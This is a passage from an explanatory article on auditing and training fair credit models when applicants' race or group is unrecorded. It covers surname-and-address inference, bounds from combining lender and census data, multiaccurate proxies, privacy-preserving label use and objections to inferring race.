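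To reliably choose the method and penalty that work best for group B, the lender needs a sample of people whose groups it knows, even if it knows α and trains without group labels. Without that sample, it could pick the settings with the highest overall accuracy, but these tend to be the ones closest to ordinary training. It could instead pick the settings with the lowest CVaR, but this may favour a model that gives everyone a 50% chance.

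### Why parity and equalized odds need more information

The lender from the first example has 1,000 applicants. Its model approves 690 of them and makes 150 mistakes, including rejecting 90 of the 720 applicants who would repay. Suppose the lender knows that group B has 200 members, 120 of whom would repay, but not who they are. The table shows possible figures for group B, with group A's corresponding figures in brackets.

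| Measure for group B | True value | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 25% (12.5%) | 0% (18.75%) | 75% (0%) |
| Approval rate | 55% (72.5%) | 15% (82.5%) | 90% (63.75%) |
| True-positive rate | 75% (90%) | 25% (100%) | 100% (85%) |

The lender can lower a group's highest possible error without group labels. If it reduces its total mistakes from 150 to 100, the error rate for group B, or any other group of 200, cannot exceed 50%. Worst-group training relies on this fact but uses graded losses instead of counts of mistakes.

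Approval rates work differently. If the lender approves 20 more people, the gap in approval rates narrows if they belong to group B and widens if they belong to group A, and the lender cannot tell which has happened. The lender can guarantee demographic parity for every possible group only by giving all applicants the same chance of approval, which would make the model useless.

Equalized odds is a partial exception because a perfect model satisfies it. If the lender rejected only 12 of the 720 repayers, group B's true-positive rate would be at least 90% regardless of who its members were, but real credit models are rarely that accurate.

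Stronger assumptions can narrow these ranges. Lin and Booth's method would work for race if the hidden classes it found were racial groups, but the lender cannot check this from unlabelled records. To pursue parity or equalized odds for a named group, the lender needs outside evidence about who belongs to that group, such as a labelled sample or a proxy with a known error rate.

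## Borrowing the sensitive attribute from another source

A lender that has never recorded race may find evidence of it elsewhere, usually in a census or survey that records people's race but not their loans. The lender's file holds its decisions and, for the loans it made, the repayments. Nobody can match the two files person by person, but they share a few proxies, such as surname, address or occupation. The lender can use these proxies to estimate how likely each applicant is to belong to group B. It can then measure some gaps between groups and train a fairer model, though with less certainty than if it had recorded race.

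### Inferring race from surname and address

American researchers and regulators often infer race by Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The method starts with the racial make-up of everyone who shares the applicant's surname, then updates it with the applicant's address. For group r, surname s and area g:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

The sum covers every group r′. Both inputs come from the US census, which provides the share of people with each common surname who belong to each group and the share of each group's members who live in each small area.

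Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and 60% to group A. The applicant's area is home to 3 in every 10,000 members of group B and 1 in every 10,000 members of group A. The probability that the applicant belongs to group B is then:

(0.4 × 0.0003) / (0.4 × 0.0003 + 0.6 × 0.0001) = 67%

A later version adds the first name. If this applicant's first name is twice as common in group A as in group B, the probability falls to 50%. The formula assumes that, within a group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live.

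*Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics with Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2023) checked these inferences against voter records from six southern states where voters report their race. Counting people as Black if the probability was above 50% identified only 30% to 52% of the Black voters, depending on the state. In North Carolina this rule was correct for 83% of voters, but counting nobody as Black would have been correct for 78%. The probabilities themselves were more useful. A random Black voter had a higher estimated probability of being Black than a random voter of another race 85% to 90% of the time, and the probabilities roughly matched the actual shares of Black voters, though they tended to be too high.

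Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, describe the method's spread through health research and finance. The CFPB used it in a car-loan case against Ally Bank that ended in a $98 million settlement in 2013. They also cite tests on mortgage data in which assigning each applicant to an inferred race tended to overstate the true gap, and the estimate depended heavily on the cut-off used to assign race. One likely reason for the overstatement is that the people above a high cut-off live in the most segregated areas. If approval rates there are low for everyone, the comparison partly measures a difference between areas.

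### Why the data give a range instead of a figure

Kallus and colleagues prove that the two files usually cannot determine the gap in approval rates, however many records they contain. Statisticians call such a quantity "not identified". The lender's file gives the approval rate in each area and the census gives the racial make-up, but neither shows the race of the residents who were approved.

The files do limit the possibilities. If an area has n applicants, of whom a are approved and b belong to group B, the number of approved members of group B lies between:

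max(0, a + b − n) and min(a, b)

If an area has 100 applicants, of whom 60 are approved and 50 belong to group B, the group's approval rate could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. It is 100% if all 50 members of the group are approved, and 20% if the other 50 applicants are all approved, which leaves 10 approvals for group B. If 95 of the applicants belong to group B, between 55 and 60 of them are approved, so the rate is between 58% and 63%.

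To measure the gap, the lender also needs an area where group A predominates, because the five group A applicants in the first area could have any approval rate from 0% to 100%. Suppose a second area has 95 applicants from group A and 5 from group B, and the lender approves 75 of the 100. Across both areas, group B's approval rate is between 55% and 65% and group A's is between 70% and 80%, so group A's rate is 5 to 25 percentage points higher. The more segregated the areas are, the more precisely the lender can estimate the gap from census data.

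An auditor can get a single figure by assuming that, among people with the same proxies, approval is unrelated to race. The estimate for the evenly mixed area would then be 60% for both groups. But this assumes that the lender treats neighbours of different races alike, which is part of what the audit is meant to test. Kallus and colleagues consider the assumption unrealistic when the proxies are as crude as a surname and an address.

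They tested their bounds on 14,903 American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. The dataset records race, so they could compare the bounds with the true gap in approval rates. The proxies were the applicant's county, income or both. Every range contained the true gap, but all were wide and included zero. Little of the width came from sampling error, so more applications would not have helped. The data had no surnames, so they could not test BISG, which would probably have given narrower ranges.

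Better proxies allowed firmer conclusions in a medical example. Kallus and colleagues studied a model that recommends a high or low dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, using records of 4,891 patients. Their proxies included gene variants related to both race and the right dose. They found that the model was less likely to recommend a high dose to Asian patients who needed one than to other patients who did. They could not determine the size or direction of the corresponding gap between Black and white patients.

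### Combining a bank's records with the census

Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, apply the same idea to a model whose rule the auditor knows or can query. A bank knows its customers' savings and occupations, and a census table gives occupation by ethnicity. The approval rate for ethnic group e is:

P(approve | e) = Σ P(approve | savings, occupation) × P(savings, occupation | e)

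The model supplies the first factor. The second is unknown because no file records both savings and ethnicity. The researchers list, on a fine grid, the combinations of savings, occupation and ethnicity that agree with both files, and calculate the gap for each. The smallest and largest gaps are the bounds.

The researchers simulated 25,000 audits, and the bounds contained the true value in all of them. This is guaranteed when the two files describe the same population, but it also happened when the researchers distorted the files so that they disagreed, as a bank's customers and the general population do. They also averaged all the possible gaps to get a single estimate. Across all the simulations, this estimate was almost exactly right on average, but in a single audit it was typically off by about 15 percentage points. A bank that runs one audit should therefore report the bounds and be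 skeptical of the average.

The method is at an early stage. The simulations used only three yes-or-no variables, and the work of listing the combinations grows exponentially as variables are added. If the files disagree, the researchers keep the census figures, so the result describes how the model would treat the general population, which may differ from the bank's own applicants.

### What a small labelled sample adds

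Elzayn and colleagues narrow the range by asking a small random sample of people for their race. Suppose a lender has two areas with 100 applicants each. In the east, 80 applicants belong to group B, and the lender approves 62 of the 100. In the west, 20 belong to group B, and the lender approves 74 of the 100. The lender can make two estimates of how much higher group A's approval rate is than group B's.

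The first method counts each applicant as a fractional member of each group. Group B's approval rate is (0.8 × 62 + 0.2 × 74)/100 = 64.4% and group A's is 71.6%, a gap of 7.2 points. The second method is a regression. Approval falls by 12 points as group B's share rises from 20% to 80%, which implies a gap of 12/0.6 = 20 points between an area with no group B members and one where everyone belongs to group B.

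The true gap lies between these estimates if two conditions hold:

- Within each area, the lender approves members of group B less often than their neighbours.
- Within each group, it approves people from the east less often than people from the west.

The labelled sample shows whether the conditions hold. Suppose the lender approves 48 of the 80 members of group B in the east and 13 of the 20 in the west. Both conditions then hold, and the gap is 14 points. Without the sample, the lender would know only that the gap was between 28 points in favour of group B and 52 points in favour of group A.

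The researchers used the voter records to measure racial gaps in a model that predicted who would vote in 2016. They used 150,000 people per state and revealed the race of 1,500. Their ranges for the gaps were on average 3.8 times narrower than those of Kallus and colleagues, and nearly always showed which group was ahead. Both methods' ranges contained the true gap once the researchers allowed for sampling error.

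The comparison omits the simplest alternative, which is to measure the gap in the 1,500 labelled people and ignore everyone else. If 300 of them were Black, that estimate would have a standard error of about 3 points, which might be good enough for many audits. The probabilities improve the estimate more when the labelled sample is smaller. Both approaches also require the labelled sample to be random. If a lender relies on volunteers, the people who state their group may be those for whom the model works best, as described at the start.

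### What an audit should report

An audit that uses inferred race should publish the range of possible gaps and the assumptions behind any single figure. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, studies a related problem, in which an audit compares several ways of making a model fairer and recommends one. Hiding some or all of the group labels from training changed the recommendation in 37% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with every label present and a different random seed changed it in 54%, so reporting only the first figure would wrongly attribute ordinary instability to the missing labels.

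The study also shows that measuring only the gaps between groups can make levelling down look like a success. Setting a separate threshold for each group to equalise the odds narrowed the gaps between combined groups, such as Black women and white men, by 8.7 points. It also lowered accuracy by 13.3 points, both for the whole population and for the worst-off combined group.

Tomar proposes nine disclosures, which answer three questions:

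| Question | What the audit should state |
|---|---|
| What did it compare? | Every method it considered, the rule for choosing among them, and which methods gave identical predictions |
| How much is the comparison worth? | How often a rerun with complete labels changes the result, what share of labels was available, and whether some groups lack labels more often |
| Who bears the cost? | Gaps between combined groups, accuracy for the worst-off group, and how often the identity of that group changes |

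Some of these are already law in some places. For example, New York City requires published audits of hiring tools to state how many people have no recorded category. The evidence for the list is limited because Tomar hid labels from training but always used the full labels to evaluate the models. The study therefore does not show how well an auditor can measure gaps when labels are also missing from the evaluation data.

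### Training with a proxy that is right on average

Measuring a gap requires one proxy for one finished model. Training is harder because the model keeps changing, and a proxy that measures the first version correctly may fail on the next. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness*, design proxies that remain valid throughout. An institution that knows people's groups trains a proxy ẑ, which gives each person a score for belonging to group B based on permitted variables. It hands the proxy to developers who don't have the labels. They estimate group B's error as:

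err(B) ≈ (sum of ẑ over the people the model gets wrong) / (sum of ẑ over everyone)

The proxy is good enough if this estimate is within a small margin α of the truth for every model the developer might choose. If the developer then limits the estimated gap between two groups, the true gap can exceed that limit by at most 2α. With α at 1 point and a limit of 3 points, the true gap is at most 5 points. Diana and colleagues call such proxies multiaccurate because their scores are correct on average over many different sets of people.

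This is a much weaker requirement than guessing each person's group correctly. The hypothetical lender's model makes 150 mistakes on 1,000 applicants, 50 of them on the 200 members of group B. Suppose a proxy scores those 150 people at one third each and the other 850 at about 0.18. The scores add up to 50 over the mistakes and 200 over everyone, which gives the correct error rate of 25% for group B. Yet every score is below one half, so a classifier that assigned people to their most likely group would put nobody in group B.

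The researchers train the proxy with two competing algorithms. One adjusts the proxy to predict group membership as closely as possible. The other searches for the model whose mistakes the proxy measures least accurately, and penalises the first algorithm for that inaccuracy. After many rounds, the researchers average the resulting proxies. The institution also needs to know which outcomes the developers will predict, or at least have a sample of similar tasks, because a model's mistakes depend on which outcome it predicts.

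For demographic parity, each person's true probability of belonging to the group is always a perfect proxy in theory. For group error, that probability is guaranteed to work only if group and outcome are unrelated among people with the same file. There is no such guarantee if, for example, members of group B repay less often than others with identical files. *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* also acknowledges that an institution can't know whether its chosen type of proxy is flexible enough until it trains one.

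### Whether weak proxies are enough

Some researchers go further and argue that a weak proxy can be preferable to a strong one, because it reveals less about each person. The case rests on arithmetic. Suppose a proxy assigns people to the right group 70% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the lender's decisions. Of the lender's 690 approved applicants, it would label 251 as group B. If x is the true number:

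0.7x + 0.3(690 − x) = 251

so x = 110, which is correct. The same calculation on all 1,000 applicants gives 200 members of group B, and the lender recovers the true approval rate of 55%. Comparing the labelled groups without this correction would have shown a gap of about 5 points instead of 17.5.

The correction multiplies random errors in the counts by 2.5. To apply it, the lender has to know the proxy's error rate, which requires a labelled sample from its own population. The proxy's mistakes must also be unrelated to the decisions, and this is the hardest condition to meet. A surname-and-address proxy is most likely to miss members of group B who live in mixed areas, and they may well have different incomes and approval rates from the rest of the group.

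The example with scores of one third shows that a multiaccurate proxy can avoid this last condition and still reveal little. But Diana and colleagues do not design for privacy. Their method trains the proxy to predict group membership closely, so the proxy will reveal people's race wherever the permitted variables do. A proxy that protects privacy would have to predict group membership only as well as is needed to measure error correctly.

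### Training with probabilities and a few true labels

Elzayn and colleagues turned their measurement method into a training method. The developer minimises the prediction loss under three constraints. The regression estimate of the gap must stay below a chosen limit, and the two conditions that make this estimate an upper bound must hold in the labelled sample. The first constraint uses everyone's probabilities, so it is less sensitive to chance than a constraint computed from a few labels.

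They tried this on Florida's voters, with labels for 1,500 of 150,000 people. They tested four limits, from 4 to 10 points, on each of the gaps in favourable predictions, true-positive rates and false-positive rates. Averaged over ten trials, the method met all 12 limits on new data. Training that applied the fairness constraint only to the labelled sample met none. A model can easily satisfy a constraint on 1,500 people by chance and then violate it on others.

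| Training on the Florida data | Limits met, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Probabilities and labelled sample | 12 |
| Earlier method for noisy group labels | 1 |
| Fairness constraint on the labelled sample, predictions trained on everyone | 0 |
| Labelled sample only | 0 |

The earlier method was not designed for demographic parity, so the researchers could test it on only eight of the 12 limits.

Accuracy was usually within 2 percentage points of that of a model trained on everyone's true race. The loss was larger at the strictest limits, often because the method narrowed the gap more than it had to. Individual runs were less reliable than the averages. The estimate bounded the true gap in about 97% of runs, according to the paper's appendix, which corrects the main text's claim that it always did. With a small neural network instead of a linear model, the method missed its limits more often,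 though it still narrowed the gaps more than training on the labelled sample did.

### Enforcing fairness only where the inference is reliable

Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji (2023), in *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime*, start from the observation that a guessed group does more harm in training when the guess is uncertain. If a fairness constraint treats a member of group A as a member of group B, the model gives up accuracy without helping group B. Their method, FairDSR, therefore leaves out the doubtful cases:

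1. Train a neural network to predict people's groups from a second dataset that records them.
2. Apply it to the main dataset many times, switching off random parts of the network each time. If the predictions for a person vary widely, that person's group is uncertain.
3. Train the main model on the main dataset, but apply the fairness constraint only to people whose predicted group is reliable.

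To make the uncertainty estimates more stable, the researchers average the network's parameters over training and use the averaged network to judge which predictions to trust.

On five datasets, FairDSR balanced fairness and accuracy better than methods that used ordinary guesses of the missing groups. In most tests, it also did better than models trained with a fairness constraint on true labels. Guesses contain no more information than true labels, and a developer with true labels could also exempt people whose group is hard to infer, as the researchers suggest. They explain that a model can discriminate most easily against people whose data reveal their group, so constraining it for other people reduces accuracy and does little for fairness.

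The exemption is risky for people who do not resemble most of their group. Suppose a developer can reliably infer the group of 120 creditworthy members of group B from their files, but not the group of another 80. If the constraint raises the true-positive rate to 90% for the first 120 and leaves it at 70% for the rest, the group's overall rate is 82%, and a check of only the first 120 would miss the difference. To detect it, the developer needs at least a small sample of people whose true groups and outcomes are known.

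Multiaccurate proxies don't exempt anyone, but Kenfack and colleagues judge that these proxies give a worse balance of fairness and accuracy than true labels do. Of the three approaches, using probabilities with a labelled sample has the clearest evidence for lenders, because researchers tested it with names and addresses, the proxies lenders have.

### Using true labels without handing them to the developer

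If someone holds the true labels, the developer may be able to use them without seeing them. Kenfack and colleagues list three ways to do this: a trusted third party (Veale and Binns, 2017), encrypted computation (Kilbertus and co-authors, 2018), and labels with added noise (Jagielski and co-authors, 2019).

A third party keeps the sensitive file, receives the lender's decisions and returns only the gap between groups. This is accurate and needs no new mathematics, but both sides need a common identifier to match their records, and the third party's file becomes a target for theft. Its answers can also reveal an individual's group. If a developer asks for group B's approval count among 200 applicants, and then among the same people without one approved applicant, the difference shows whether that person belongs to group B. The third party therefore has to limit the questions or make its answers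 less precise. In the EU, rules on passing sensitive data to other parties may prevent the arrangement unless the third party collects the labels itself.

With encrypted computation, no single institution needs to see the labels. Each person splits their label into two numbers that are meaningless on their own, and gives one to the lender and the other to a regulator. Suppose three approved applicants have labels 1, 0 and 1, where 1 means group B. They send the lender random digits, say 7, 4 and 2. They send the regulator 4, 6 and 9, chosen so that the last digit of each applicant's sum is their label. The lender's digits add up to 13 and the regulator's to 19. The last digit of the combined total, 32, shows that two of the approved applicants belong to group B, without revealing to either side which two.

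Counting takes little computation, but training a whole model this way takes many more calculations and messages than ordinary training. The lender and the regulator must not collude, and people still have to supply their labels. The developer cannot inspect those labels for errors. The final gap can leak information, as the third party's answers can, because encryption protects the inputs but not the result.

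The lender can collect noisy labels without a partner if people add the noise themselves. They can do this by randomised response, the coin-tossing survey described earlier, in which they report their true group 75% of the time. A member of group B is then only three times as likely to report "group B" as a member of the other group. These reports are a deliberately weak proxy, but the correction for weak proxies works as intended because the lender knows the exact error rate and the errors are unrelated to its decisions.

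The coin tosses make the estimate less precise. If all 1,000 of the lender's applicants answered this way, the tosses alone would give the estimated gap in approval rates a standard error of about 8 points, compared with a true gap of 17.5 points. With 100,000 applicants, the standard error would be 0.8 points. Noisy labels therefore work much better for a national bank than for a small lender, and they work worst for the small groups that most need checking.

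### Objections to inferring race

The voter records support the FTC's complaint that inferred race is often wrong for minorities. This objection is strongest when someone uses inferred race to decide how to treat an individual. If a regulator compensated 100 borrowers who each had a 60% chance of belonging to a mistreated group, about 40 payments would go to the wrong people, and members whose names or addresses are unusual for the group would get nothing. The objection is weaker against audits that use the probabilities to calculate a range for the whole group, since those audits don't depend on classifying individuals correctly.

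Using guessed races in training falls between these uses. No one assigns a race to a new applicant, but a wrong guess about a past applicant can change the model's decisions about similar people. American law is also unsettled on whether lenders may use race in training, and a guessed race may be no safer legally than a recorded one.

People may also object to an institution inferring something they chose not to disclose. In the EU, the inference may itself count as processing sensitive data, in which case a bank would need an exception under the GDPR or the AI Act before calculating the probabilities. It is less clear whether the same rule covers a very weak proxy. A score that barely varies between people reveals almost nothing about any individual, but the bank would still be using it to learn about ethnic groups.

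Asking people directly avoids guesswork and secrecy, and a random sample can be small. Elzayn and colleagues note that Meta has begun inviting users to state their race in voluntary surveys, after agreeing in a 2022 legal settlement to measure racial disparities in its advertising. Regulation B gives American lenders less freedom to ask, but they could use the self-test exception to collect a labelled sample, and would then need to infer race only for the customers they had not asked.
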